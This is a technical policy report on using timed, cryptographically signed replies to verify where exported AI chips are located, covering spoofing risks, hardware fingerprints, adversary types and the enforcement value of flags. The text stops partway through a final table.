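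1. The key holder chooses a string of random bits and sends the verifier a commitment to them. The commitment does not reveal the bits, but it prevents the key holder from changing them later.
2. The verifier sends one random bit. The key holder immediately combines it with the first secret bit, answering 0 if the two are the same and 1 if they differ. The verifier times the answer.
3. They repeat this with the remaining bits.
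4. The key holder reveals the secret bits and signs the record of everything both sides sent. The verifier checks the signature, the commitment and every answer.

A distant key holder could answer early only by guessing the verifier's next bit. Each guess has an even chance of being right, so the chance of guessing correctly in all 64 rounds is 1 in 2⁶⁴. Signing speed doesn't affect the measurement, because signing happens after the verifier stops timing.

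Brands and Chaum's verifier uses the slowest round, since a lucky guess can make any single round look fast. On the internet, the slowest of 64 rounds would probably be one delayed by congestion. To adapt the method for GPUs, a landmark could send 128 random bits in one packet, and the GPU could combine them with 128 secret bits in one step. Nobody can guess 128 bits, so the landmark could repeat the exchange 20 times with new secrets and keep the shortest time, as it would with ordinary signed replies. The longer message takes slightly more time to transmit, which matters over a few meters, where every nanosecond adds 15 cm to the measured distance, but not over tens of kilometers.

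The GPU itself has to do the combining, or the exchange would locate the CPU instead. The GPU also has to use each secret only once and sign the challenge it received. Otherwise the host could send it a made-up challenge in advance, work out the secret from the answer, and give that secret to a computer near the landmark. When the GPU meets both requirements, the signed record will contain the made-up challenge and the landmark will reject it. These protections don't help if someone has copied the signing key out of the chip.

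The H100 already has keys for fast encrypted communication, but a reply that used one of them would not prove that it came from the GPU. The chip and Nvidia's driver derive these keys from a secret they share, according to Gu and colleagues, and the driver runs on the owner's computer.

There may be an even simpler way to get a quick signed reply. If the attestation key uses ECDSA, the most common elliptic-curve signature method, the signature consists of two numbers, r and s (a different s from the one above):

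r = the x-coordinate of k × G

s = k⁻¹ (h + r × d) mod n

Here k is a random number that the chip uses once, d is its private key, h is the hash of the message, and G and n are public constants. The slow step is multiplying the curve point G by k, which doesn't depend on the message. The chip could therefore prepare k⁻¹, r and r × d before the challenge arrived, and then need only to hash the challenge, add and multiply. Using the same k twice would reveal the private key, so the firmware would have to be written carefully.

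### Could a firmware update add it?

The H100 already seems to have most of the necessary parts. IAPS names its GSP and confidential-computing features as candidates for signed location checks. Gu and colleagues describe both the GSP and SEC2 as programmable microcontrollers, and the GSP's firmware normally comes with Nvidia's driver, so Nvidia can change it with a driver release. The H100 must also be able to generate secret random numbers, because it needs them for the key exchange that starts an encrypted session.

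Only Nvidia could make the update, because the chip checks Nvidia's signature before it runs any firmware. This check also prevents an owner from installing a version that reveals the secret bits early. The new firmware would change the attestation key, which the chip derives partly from measurements of its firmware. The landmarks should still be able to identify the GPU, because the fused identity key would certify the new attestation key at the next reset and the chain of certificates would still lead to the same GPU.

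The speed of the reply would depend on how the processors share the work. SEC2 can read the identity key, but the driver normally sends its commands to the GSP. If the GSP could answer the quick exchange alone and leave the signature to SEC2, the reply might take no longer than the 31 microseconds needed to submit a job on an eight-GPU B200 system, and processing would add only about 5 km to the measured distance. If the answer had to pass between processors or wait for the GSP to finish other work, it would take longer and vary more. Nvidia would probably have to write and test the update separately for Hopper and Blackwell because SEC2's role differs between them.

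According to Avellar and Grunewald, each chip needs secure storage for a unique key, a limited interface for challenges, and software to communicate with the landmarks. Nvidia's chips already have the key. The rest looks like a moderate job for Nvidia, which wrote the existing firmware, although no one has publicly demonstrated a timed exchange with a later signature on any of these GPUs. A firmware update that only made the existing report available to landmarks would be easier, but it would help little in Taipei or Gdańsk unless the chip could produce that report in well under a millisecond.

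### What Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence covers

Nvidia is in the best position to know how fast its chips answer. Its Fleet Intelligence service already covers many of them, and the November requirement for newer cloud companies outside the United States should add more. Cloud companies run many GPUs under varying loads, so the service could show how much response times vary in practice, which a laboratory test of one chip cannot show.

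It is unclear from the public accounts whether the latency measurement and the cryptographic confirmation of each GPU are part of the same exchange. If the service times ordinary messages to the host and requests the GPU's signed report separately, slow signing would not affect the location estimate, but the estimate would be for the host rather than the GPU. This makes no difference for an honest cloud company, since its hosts and GPUs are in the same racks.

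It is also unclear which chip generations the service can confirm cryptographically. Nertney's white paper describes attestation for the H100, a Hopper chip, and Intel (2026) lists the H100 and B200 as chips that its own attestation service can check, alone or in groups. But in December 2025, when Nvidia was developing the location feature, a company official said that Blackwell had more security features for attestation than Hopper or the older Ampere chips, The Standard reported. Nvidia was still examining options for the earlier generations. Avellar and Grunewald's September 2026 guide repeats that the feature would debut on Blackwell.

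Published accounts don't establish whether Nvidia has since added Hopper to the location feature, or how the service treats Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Adding Hopper would matter for enforcement because H100s and H200s reached foreign data centers in large numbers before Blackwell did, and smugglers have already had the chance to move many of them. Ampere chips such as the A100 would be harder to add. The H100 was Nvidia's first GPU with confidential computing, so an A100 probably cannot produce the same kind of signed report. If it lacks a fused identity key, no firmware update could give it one.

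## How far a distant chip can be made to look near

Faster signing would help honest owners pass a location check, but a dishonest owner wants a GPU in forbidden territory to pass too. Physics limits what that owner can do. A valid signed reply that beats the vacuum-speed deadline shows that the GPU is outside the forbidden territory. The result holds whatever the owner has done to the network or the host computer, as long as four conditions hold:

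- Nobody can predict the challenge.
- The landmark is honest, and its clock and recorded position are right.
- The deadline assumes the vacuum speed of light and allows nothing extra for processing time.
- Only the GPU can sign with its key.

Using a long random number as the challenge makes it hard to guess, and requiring replies to several independent landmarks reduces the risk from a compromised one. It is harder to protect the signing key and to ensure that signals travel no faster than assumed.

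### Replies that arrive late

Added delay only enlarges the circle around the landmark within which the chip could be. It can prevent proof that a chip in Kuala Lumpur is outside China, but it can't help a chip in Hainan meet the deadline.

Systems that report a most likely position are easier to mislead. Suppose two landmarks are 1,000 km apart and a chip is on the line between them, 200 km from the western one. The timings put it within 300 km of the western landmark and within 900 km of the eastern one, so it must be between 100 and 300 km from the western one. A system that reports the middle of that range locates the chip correctly. If extra delay raises the western limit to 700 km, the range becomes 100 to 700 km and the system reports 400 km. That is 200 km off, although the chip is still within the range.

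Brass and Aarne of IAPS cite a 2010 study by Gill and colleagues in which added delay moved a computer's estimated position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. *Internet Location Verification* (2018), a thesis on checking where internet users are, attributes this weakness to the processing that makes delay-based estimates accurate. That processing treats a long delay as information about distance, and the person being checked controls the delay's length.

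Delay can also defeat a check that tests only whether the claimed place is within the possible region. According to IAPS, Gondree and Peterson set this kind of deception aside in their 2013 method because they didn't need to know whether other places were in the region too, but this matters a great deal for export controls. The possible region around a landmark is a circle centered on it, and a delayed reply only makes the circle larger. A chip anywhere on Earth could therefore pass such a check with a landmark next door to its claimed site. Only distant landmarks could catch it, by receiving a reply too quickly for a chip at that site.

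IAPS gives the example of a chip registered in Canada that is really in South Africa. The owner could delay the chip's replies until the region of possible locations covered both countries, but a region that large would look very suspicious. With a reply deadline, nobody has to judge how suspicious a region looks, because the late reply fails.

### Replies that arrive early

Timing loses its physical guarantee if the verifier treats the speed of light in glass fiber as the limit for all signals, or assumes the even lower speeds of ordinary internet traffic. Some supporters of timing say that nobody can make a reply arrive sooner. Scott Best of the chip company Rambus told Semiconductor Engineering that the internet can carry a ping at only about two thirds of the speed of light, which takes about 20 milliseconds from coast to coast in the United States. He is right about glass fiber, but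 other signals can travel faster.

The possible error has a ceiling. Let C(RTT) be the distance limit that a calibrated system gives for a reply. The chip's true distance cannot exceed 150 × RTT, so the chip can be farther away than the system thinks by at most

greatest error = 150 × RTT − C(RTT)

If the chip's only connection is fiber, 100 replaces 150. The table applies both formulas to the earlier illustrative calibration curve, which allowed distances of up to 500 km at 10 milliseconds, 1,300 km at 20 and 1,600 km at 40.

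| RTT | Calibrated limit | Physical bound | Greatest error over fiber | Greatest error over any link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 500 km | 1,500 km | 500 km | 1,000 km |
| 20 ms | 1,300 km | 3,000 km | 700 km | 1,700 km |
| 30 ms | 1,450 km | 4,500 km | 1,550 km | 3,050 km |
| 40 ms | 1,600 km | 6,000 km | 2,400 km | 4,400 km |

If a system calculates the maximum distance from the speed of light in fiber instead of a fitted curve, a chip can be up to 50 km beyond that limit for each millisecond of round-trip time, or 1,500 km at 30 milliseconds. Using the speed of light in a vacuum reduces this gap to zero.

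These ceilings are useful because they don't depend on how clever the adversary is, but real errors would usually be smaller. Cables bend, and equipment takes time to pass a signal from one medium to another. IAPS thinks this delay might make links faster than fiber impractical. Each millisecond of processing that the owner cannot avoid also shrinks the gap by 150 km. IAPS found no published calculation of how much time an adversary could save, because researchers had mostly assumed that adversaries would use the ordinary internet.

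Another way to judge a deadline is to work out how fast a forbidden chip's connection would have to be to meet it:

speed needed = 2 × distance / deadline

To meet the calibrated deadline of 30 milliseconds for Osaka, a chip in Shanghai would need a connection that covered 91 km per millisecond. Ordinary traffic between Tokyo and Osaka covers about 86 km per millisecond, and a signal in straight fiber covers 200.

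The fiber-speed deadline for Singapore, a round-trip time of 20 milliseconds, is much stronger. It rules out Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, because the signal would have to travel at 380 km per millisecond, which is faster than light. It also rules out Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, if the connection there is fiber. The signal would need to travel at 260 km per millisecond, which is too fast for any glass fiber but might in principle be possible through air or space.

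A private link can cost little compared with the chips. IAPS roughly estimates that leasing a strand of fiber between Kaliningrad and Gdańsk would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month, and says that many potential adversaries probably already have such lines. The replies are tiny, so one line could serve a whole data center. Split across 1,000 GPUs, even the highest estimate is $117 per GPU per month.

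Repeated checks can reduce the error below the ceiling. A distant chip that uses up the slack in the deadline has less room for ordinary delays, so it misses the deadline more often than an honest chip. Rajaraman and colleagues simulated this effect for their 5G design, setting the deadline so that about one honest reply in 1,000 would miss it. On the low-delay cell, an extra 50 km of fiber made 1% of replies late, 150 km made 27% late, and 300 km made all of them late. When they flagged any chip that missed the deadline at least nine times in 1,000 checks, they caught 14 of 20 simulated chips at 50 km and all 20 at 100 km. On an ordinary 5G cell, 0.4% of replies were late even with 1,000 km of extra fiber.

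Those results assume that, apart from the extra fiber, the distant chip's connection is no better than an honest chip's. Rajaraman and colleagues call their formula for hidden distance an estimate, not a security guarantee. They also leave open how a verifier can set the deadline without interference from the chip's owner, who would benefit from a later one.

Best warned that if a chip locates itself by timing its pings to well-known servers, it could be talking to imitations of them inside a private data center. The servers must therefore authenticate their messages. This problem does not arise when a landmark times the chip using the landmark's own clock.

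### What a record of the route can reveal

A deadline based on ordinary internet speeds would be safer if the verifier could tell when a reply had taken an unusual path. IAPS says that traceroute (a tool that lists the routers a packet passes through), internet providers' logs, and information from the exchange points where networks meet could help detect this. But it lists as an open question whether anyone can make private fiber detectable enough to stop adversaries from using it.

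Traceroute depends on the addresses that routers report, and the routers closest to the chip may belong to its owner. It also lists the routers without showing the cables between them, so a 50 km link and a 1,500 km link can look the same except for the delay.

That delay is useful evidence if the last independent router is known. Suppose a reply passes through a Tokyo provider's router, but the GPU is in Shanghai. Light needs at least 11.7 milliseconds to travel from the router to the GPU and back, so the signed reply should arrive at least that much later than the router's own answer. But *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* notes that network equipment often gives pings low priority. A router that is slow to answer pings can hide part of the extra distance. If the provider is trustworthy enough for its router to serve as evidence, it would be better to put a landmark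 at the provider's site.

Provider logs are harder for an owner to falsify. They could show which customer's line the traffic came from, but not necessarily where a private line behind that customer ends. The verifier would also need the cooperation of providers in several countries. So an odd route is a good reason to investigate a chip, but a normal-looking one doesn't prove the chip is where its owner claims. Nobody appears to have measured how often these methods would catch a private link to a GPU.

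### Timing locates whoever holds the key

A timed, signed reply gives a GPU's location only if no other device has its key. If a computer in Singapore had a copy of the key from a GPU in Shenzhen, it could answer for that GPU, and a more accurate clock or a tighter deadline would not prevent this.

Physical access to a chip puts its key at risk, and Tee and Happel point out that Nvidia did not design its confidential-computing protections to resist advanced attacks by someone who has the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats key extraction as the main security problem for location checks and says it is unclear how well the H100 protects its key, which seems the fairest summary of the public evidence. Some supporters call the key "unextractable", but that is a design goal, and only attempts by skilled, independent testers could show how close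 Nvidia came to meeting it.

The damage from a successful attack would depend on whether it works on one chip or on all of them. Each GPU has its own key, so someone who extracted one could impersonate only that chip. A smuggler with 10,000 GPUs would have to extract 10,000 keys. A flaw shared by every H100 would remove that protection, and so would a leak of the manufacturer's records if it kept copies of the keys.

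A private link can make every chip in a building look closer to a landmark if distance is calculated from ordinary internet speeds. With a vacuum-speed deadline, the link doesn't help, and the owner needs a separate key for every GPU unless the GPUs share a flaw. This difference in cost is a strong argument for the vacuum-speed deadline.

### One identity in two places

A central registry of chips could sometimes notice a copied key. Suppose two landmarks D km apart receive valid replies from the same identity, and their timings give circles with radii r₁ and r₂. If the replies arrive at the same time and

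r₁ + r₂ < D

then the circles do not touch, and no single chip could have sent both. If the replies arrive t hours apart, the registry has to allow for someone moving the chip at up to u km per hour. The replies then conflict if

D − r₁ − r₂ > u × t

For example, Singapore and Dubai are about 5,800 km apart. A 12-millisecond reply measured in Singapore must come from within 1,800 km of Singapore, and a 3-millisecond reply measured in Dubai must come from within 450 km of Dubai. The two replies therefore come from places at least 3,550 km apart. An airliner at 900 km per hour would need almost four hours to fly that far, so two such replies within three hours would show that two devices were using one key. Since nobody can remove a GPU from a rack, fly it abroad and install it in four hours, the registry could reasonably use a longer interval.

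The registry can detect a copied identity by comparing replies only if both devices answer. A GPU in Shenzhen can train models without ever contacting a landmark, so if only the copy in Singapore answers, the registry records one identity in the expected place. This case matters most for smuggling.

Duplicate identities could also escape notice when the two devices are close, because their circles would overlap. Gdańsk and Kaliningrad are only 100 km apart, so ordinary replies from both would be consistent with a single chip. The identities of retired chips might also be reused. Maarten Bron of the test-equipment company Keysight told Semiconductor Engineering that if someone could extract the secrets from discarded hardware, a GPU could in theory take on "an entirely different life". A registry would reveal this only if the previous owner had reported the chip out of service.

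IAPS thinks that a registry would make spoofing at scale impractical for most adversaries other than states. Delay and faster links can move a chip's apparent position only so far, so a smuggler would need many chips registered near the place where they were really running. This is a good argument against false timings, but a much weaker one against a copied key, which can answer from the registered address however far away the GPU is. The registry would also need to be complete. Avellar wants it to cover chips that companies re-export from third countries, but concedes that some governments may not cooperate.

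An on-site inspector could check whether an identity belongs to a real GPU, since a computer that only held a copied key could not pass as one in person. Avellar suggests using serial numbers as a first screening and confirming them by having the powered-on chip sign.

### Replacing the key with a fingerprint

Tee and Happel try to remove the need for a secret key. Two GPUs of the same model are never identical, because manufacturing leaves tiny differences that affect how quickly each part of the chip works. Tee and Happel's program measures these differences and gives a result that a verifier can compare with an earlier one.

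In each round of the program, one thread in each of the chip's processing blocks races to read a shared counter and add one to it. The number a thread reads shows its place in the order, which differs from one GPU to another. The program repeats this over many rounds and joins the results from all the blocks into a single fingerprint.

If the fingerprint were always the same, an owner could record it and send the recording after moving the GPU. So the program takes a number, called a seed, that determines which thread each block uses in a round and how long the thread waits before it joins the race. A different seed gives a different fingerprint. Before the chip is sold, the manufacturer runs the program with many secret seeds and stores the results. Later, a landmark picks a seed it has not used before, sends it to the GPU and compares the answer with the stored result.

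Tee and Happel tested this on 24 rented H200s, using two seeds and running each seed ten times on every GPU, for 480 runs. They used eight of each ten runs as the stored record and tried to identify the GPU from the other two:

- With one run, the closest stored fingerprint belonged to the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Guessing would have been right about 4% of the time.
- With two runs, using whichever matched better, they identified the right GPU every time. The 95% confidence interval goes down to 98.5%.

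In a separate test with eight GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

This is a promising result for a small prototype, but as Tee and Happel say, it is still a long way from a system for hundreds of thousands of chips. Among 100,000 GPUs, the closest wrong match would probably be much more similar than it was among 24. A landmark would have an easier task in one respect, because it would know which GPU was supposed to answer and would compare the reply with that GPU's record alone. But it would need a threshold for accepting a match, and the published accuracy figures don't show how many wrong chips would pass or how well the fingerprint would resist deliberate imitation. The test also did not establish whether a GPU's fingerprint stays the same after years of use, shipping, or a change of temperature.

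Registration is slow because every check needs a fresh seed. Daily checks for five years would use about 1,800 seeds. At eight stored runs per seed and 2.9 seconds per run, registering each GPU would take nearly 12 hours before it left the factory. Weekly checks would cut that to less than two hours. Chips already abroad have no stored fingerprints, so someone would first have to measure each one in a place where the owner could not substitute another GPU.

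Two other studies support the basic idea but not the whole system. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) compared two L40s, data center GPUs from the generation before Blackwell. Their average memory delays were almost identical, at 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles, but the pattern of delays across their processing blocks differed by far more than the measurement noise. A classifier distinguished the cards every time, though the study tested only two. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* reports that the pattern on an RTX 5090 barely changed during six hours at full load. Both studies measured fixed patterns, which lack Tee and Happel's protection against recordings.

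Some fingerprints identify only a GPU's model. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses tiny rounding differences in calculations to check whether the work ran on the right type of GPU. Another GPU of the same type would give the same answer. That suits the paper's purpose, but if the method were used for export controls, an owner could keep one legal H200 to reply in place of any number that had gone to China.

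### Can a fingerprint meet a reply deadline?

Tee and Happel's program is currently too slow to meet the deadline for ruling out Hainan from Singapore. It takes 2.9 seconds, about 220 times as long as the deadline allows.

The landmark would have to subtract the running time and judge distance from the remainder. A chip in Kuala Lumpur has only about 6 milliseconds to spare, so the fastest possible running time would have to be known to within about 0.2%. Tee and Happel give the running time only as about 2.9 seconds and don't report how much it varies.

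If the key is no longer secret, the quick reply itself has to depend on the GPU's physical traits, and the GPU has to produce it within a few milliseconds. Timing a quick exchange and asking for the fingerprint afterward, as with slow signatures, would not be enough. A computer near the landmark could use a copied key in the quick exchange, and the real GPU could supply the fingerprint from anywhere a few seconds later. The fingerprint would show that the GPU still existed, but not where it was. The race between blocks might still work with far fewer rounds, but Tee and Happel have not shown that it would, and a shorter race would give the landmark less evidence to compare.

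A slow fingerprint could still be useful during an inspection, because an inspector who ran the program on a GPU could check that it was the registered chip without relying on its serial number or key. Avellar describes a case where this might have helped. In 2026, prosecutors charged three men with links to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The indictment alleges that the scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for equipment that was already gone.

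### Careless smugglers, cautious companies and states

IAPS sorts adversaries by how much they will spend and how much they fear discovery. The minimally adversarial group spends little and strongly wants to avoid being caught. The covertly adversarial group, where IAPS places shell companies and firms such as Huawei, will spend substantial sums but also wants to stay hidden. The openly adversarial group consists of hostile states and their intelligence agencies, which have large resources and do not mind being found out. A careless smuggler fits none of these groups because he may not fear discovery much, but like the minimally adversarial group, he spends little on deception.

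The table shows how reliably each check avoids passing a chip in forbidden territory. The ratings are judgments based on the evidence above and assume honest landmarks.

| Check | Careless smuggler | Company that fears exposure | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely position | Probably reliable | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Deadline based on ordinary internet speeds | Reliable | Unreliable if the company has a better link | Unreliable |
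| Deadline at fiber speed | Reliable | Probably reliable | Uncertain |
| Deadline at vacuum speed | Reliable | Reliable while the key stays inside the chip | Only as good as the key |
| Hardware fingerprint within a deadline | Not yet possible | Not yet possible | Not yet possible |

A careless smuggler has neither a private line nor the means to copy a chip's signing key, so his chips should miss any deadline for signed replies, even one with a generous allowance for poor connections.

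Cautious companies are the hardest case to judge. The Super Micro allegations suggest that people in the trade will go to great trouble to fool an inspector, so they might well rent a cable. IAPS still thinks even an imperfect check would probably deter these companies, because they would have to keep their story consistent all the time and a single mistake could expose them. This is plausible for a deception that needs constant adjustment, such as delaying replies to different landmarks by different amounts, but a private line needs much less attention once it works. Deterrence is therefore a weak reason to accept an ordinary-speed deadline near a border. A vacuum-speed deadline and a nearby landmark there would force a company to attack the keys one by one.

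Timing makes spoofing harder for a state but does not rule it out. A state can afford fast links and well-equipped laboratories, and it can examine as many captured or purchased chips as it likes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that if governments used chips' own security features to show compliance with an agreement, those features would have to be unusually secure, and governments might need to replace chips that fell short. IAPS still sees some value in making a state build and maintain a deception, which costs money and sometimes fails.

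Stronger protection for the key would help against both companies and states. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses a tamper-proof enclosure around the GPU and a small secure processor that would handle the location check. The chip could destroy itself if someone tried to open the enclosure. The report estimates that developing the design would take one to two years, and that mass-producing it and fitting it to existing chips would take another year. An exporter could install such enclosures before shipping new GPUs, but fitting them to chips already abroad would require the cooperation of their current owners, which smugglers would not give.

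## What a late or missing reply is worth to an enforcement agency

A smuggler who cannot copy a signing key or rent a fast link can still unplug the network cable. The landmark then receives no reply, and an official has to decide what the silence means. Late and even timely replies also need interpreting, because each result has both innocent and guilty causes:

| Result | Innocent causes | Guilty causes |
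|---|---|---|
| In time | The chip is where it should be | A copied key; a fast link, if the deadline assumes ordinary speeds; a move to an unapproved owner in a permitted country |
| Late | Congestion, a roundabout route, a firewall that inspects traffic, a busy host, a lawful resale to a badly connected site | The chip is in forbidden territory and still online |
| Absent | Maintenance, a power failure, a firewall that blocks the challenge, an isolated network, storage, shipping | The holder has moved the chip and keeps it offline |

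A timely reply is the most informative result. With a deadline based on the speed of light in a vacuum, it shows that the chip is where it is allowed to be, unless someone has copied the key. But this proof goes out of date quickly. If an agency checks chips weekly and allows four weeks of silence before it acts, a smuggler who moves a chip just after a check has about five weeks' head start.

A slightly late reply still rules out some places. If a chip registered in Malaysia replies to a Singapore landmark after 14 milliseconds, one millisecond past the deadline, it is within 2,100 km of Singapore. It could be on the island of Hainan, but not on the Chinese mainland. A reply after 60 milliseconds could have come from anywhere in China.

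Anyone who understands the check would rather keep a diverted chip offline than let it reply late. Late replies would therefore come mostly from honest owners and careless smugglers, while most diverted chips would not reply at all. But many chips with honest owners don't reply either. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to the mainland. A chip in a warehouse has no power and cannot sign a reply, so Avellar and Grunewald list shipping and warehousing as stages where timing gives officials little visibility.

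### How many flags would be true

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 controlled chips are abroad and smugglers have diverted 1% of them. A check for late or missing replies flags 70% of the diverted chips and misses the others, perhaps because their holders have fast links or copied keys. It also flags 2% of the chips that were not diverted. The check would then flag 700 diverted chips and 1,980 others, so about 26% of the flagged chips would be diverted.

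- Diverted chips flagged: 1,000 × 70% = 700
- Honest chips flagged: 99,000 × 2% = 1,980
- Share of flags that are true: 700 / 2,680 = about 26%

Nearly three quarters of the flagged chips would be honest, although the check wrongly flags only one honest chip in 50. Honest chips outnumber diverted ones by 99 to 1, so even this small error rate produces more false flags than correct ones. The flags would still be useful leads, because 26% of the flagged chips would be diverted, compared with 1% of all chips. Among the 97,320 chips without a flag, 300 would be diverted, or about 0.3%.

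With d for the share of chips that smugglers have diverted, h for the share of diverted chips that the check flags, and f for the share of honest chips that it flags, the general formula is

share of flags that are true = d × h / (d × h + (1 − d) × f)

The result depends heavily on d. With the same 70% and 2%, it changes as follows:

| Share of chips diverted | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|
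| 0.1% | 3% |
| 1% | 26% |
| 5% | 65% |
| 10% | 80% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Feldgoise told Tavenner that prosecutions and journalism have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, which is only a minimum, and that it makes a big difference whether 50% or 90% of smuggling is still hidden. Total smuggling would be twice the known amount in the first case and ten times the known amount in the second. That is a fivefold difference, the same as between the 1% and 5% rows.

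A stricter deadline can make the flags less informative. If a vacuum-speed deadline flagged every diverted chip but also 20% of the others, only about 5% of flags would be correct. If the agency then added enough landmarks to cut that 20% to 1%, about half of the flags would be correct, and still no diverted chip would pass. Adding landmarks is therefore a better way to reduce false alarms than loosening the deadline, though it costs more.

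### Repeated checks and shared causes

Repeating the check removes false alarms caused by random delay. Suppose that 1.5% of honest chips miss any given check because of passing congestion, and another 0.5% miss every check because their provider sends traffic by a roundabout route. The agency flags a chip only after it misses checks on three separate days. If congestion on those days is unrelated, an honest chip will miss all three because of congestion about three times in a million, which is less than one chip in this example. The 495 chips with roundabout routes stay flagged however often the agency repeats the check. If the same 700 diverted chips also miss all three checks, about 59% of the flagged chips are now diverted ones.

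The agency also needs a rule for chips that sometimes pass. Under a vacuum-speed deadline, one timely reply outweighs any number of late ones. The same rule would be unsafe if the deadline were based on ordinary internet speeds. A smuggled chip on a good private line that met such a deadline only 5% of the time would pass at least once in 20 checks about 64% of the time.

Because neighboring chips share a connection, the 1,980 false flags could all come from one badly connected data center, and its provider might be able to explain them in one conversation. Diverted chips may come in smaller batches. Kondi identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Chinese universities in the study paid about $30,000 per chip. At that price, the average shipment held about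 nine chips, roughly one server's worth. These shipments may not be typical, since Kondi counted only chips that the documents explicitly named, and some alleged schemes are far larger.

The share of investigations that find smuggling can therefore differ greatly from the share of flags that are true. If the 700 diverted chips were in 78 batches of nine and all the false flags came from one data center, 78 of 79 investigations would find smuggling. If the diverted chips all came from one site and the false flags were in 220 batches of nine, only one of 221 investigations would find it.

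Comparing a flagged chip with its neighbors can help explain the flag. If every chip in a building starts replying late on the same afternoon, the internet provider has probably changed its routing. If one server goes silent while the rest of its rack answers on time, the internet connection is not the cause, and the owner should be able to produce the server or a repair record. This comparison doesn't work if a smuggler moves the whole rack.

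### What an official can do with a flag

A late reply means little unless the official knows where the chip is supposed to be and who owns it. Some H200s may lawfully be in China because the US government has allowed some sales, so a late reply from one of those is no cause for concern. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* argues that a registry of owners and expected locations would make odd results easier to interpret. It also advises against automatic penalties until tests confirm the system's accuracy. In the example above, automatic penalties would affect nearly three undiverted chips for every diverted one.

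BIS does not have such a registry. According to Avellar and Grunewald, its license applications and export filings show how many chips went to each buyer over time, but not what is at a site now. The general record-keeping rules do not require buyers to keep inventory logs, but data centers in BIS's Validated End User program, which pre-approves certain buyers, must keep them and report twice a year.

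Avellar and Grunewald suggest a sequence of checks that would resolve most odd results without an inspection. Timing would run continuously, and an odd result could lead to a live video tour in which an auditor tells the owner's staff where to point the camera. Officials would visit only for high-risk exports and for results that the owner could not explain. The video tour is better at clearing up honest mistakes than at exposing a careful fraud, because owners can stage a video or generate one with AI.

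A flag could also change what a chipmaker is responsible for. Nvidia and the server makers aren't liable for what a reseller does with their products unless they know the reseller plans to divert them. But under BIS guidance, an exporter must ask questions when a transaction shows warning signs, and may not deliberately avoid information. If a large batch of chips sold through one reseller stopped replying, Nvidia would probably have to treat that as a warning sign when the reseller ordered more.

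The chips may be beyond reach by then. BIS can impose civil penalties on a foreign reseller on its own, but a criminal case requires a Justice Department indictment and usually extradition. The main practical benefit of a true flag may be stopping the next shipment to the same buyer.

### Timing compared with inspections

CSET compared how many diverted chips timing and physical inspection would detect per dollar. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modeling each method's cost and expected number of detections. Inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than timing in any scenario.

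That is a strong result, although running many scenarios does not test the assumptions they all share. The likely reason for the result is that a landmark costs about the same whether it checks a thousand chips or a million, while every new site needs another inspection. CSET also finds that timing scales better as companies deploy more chips.

A rough calculation shows how much scale matters. Its numbers are again invented, except for the cost of the landmarks, which is $12.5 million a year, the top of the IAPS range. Suppose the same 100,000 chips are spread over 1,000 sites and each visit costs $20,000. Inspectors who visit every site find all 1,000 diverted chips. Timing finds 700, and inspectors then have to visit one site in ten to follow up the flags.

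| Chips abroad | Inspecting every site, per diverted chip found | Timing and follow-up visits, per diverted chip found |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $20,000 | about $20,700 |
| 1,000,000 | $20,000 | about $4,600 |

With 100,000 chips, timing and inspections cost nearly the same. With ten times as many chips and sites, inspections cost ten times as much, but the landmarks do not. If the landmarks cost $2.5 million, the low end of the range, timing would be far cheaper than inspections at either scale.

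If good information let inspectors find 300 of the 1,000 diverted chips by visiting the 50 riskiest sites, each find would cost about $3,300, less than timing in either row. CSET's result means inspectors never had an advantage that large in its scenarios. Real tips might sometimes provide one, and the agency should act on them whether or not it runs landmarks.

Chips found per dollar is also an incomplete measure of value because it leaves out the strength of the evidence. A prosecutor can use an inspector's discovery of an empty rack or a fake server, while a late reply only gives the agency a reason to inspect.

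### Chips and users that location data would miss

Even a perfect timing system would provide no information about chips that never enrolled. The hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers may have taken to China in 2024 and 2025 will not reply to a landmark, and neither will chips whose owners never install the software. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays a Tech Times report that, according to Nvidia, the company's location service supports attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, which would leave out the H100 and H200. Nvidia has not announced when its new requirement for foreign cloud companies starts, which models it covers, or what will happen to companies that refuse.

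If a chip enrolled and later went offline, the registry would still show who had it last, which is often what an investigator wants to know. But the name may not help if a front company bought the chips and then closed.

Location data also can't show who is using a chip, so it would miss a company in Shenzhen that rents GPUs in Malaysia. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls remote access through the cloud "a path of least resistance" for organizations that want to get around limits on physical exports. If location checks made smuggling harder, some buyers would probably switch to renting.

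Officials need tools other than timing to control remote access to chips. Martin reports that the Commerce Department has issued new rules on remote access to GPU servers that concern countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, and that Nvidia plans to apply them worldwide. Enforcing the rules requires records of cloud customers and the computing they buy. Timing can help by showing which country a rented chip is in, and therefore which government could demand those records.

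### Country, city or building

Enforcement questions differ greatly in the precision they need. IAPS distinguishes between showing that a chip is not in a certain place, showing that it is in a known place, finding it wherever it is in the world, and detecting that it has moved since its owner installed it.

CSET says timing can locate a chip to within about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to the Tech Times report that Voltgrid News cites. That is precise enough to rule out a distant country, but not to tell neighboring data centers apart.

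| Question | Precision needed | What tests have shown |
|---|---|---|
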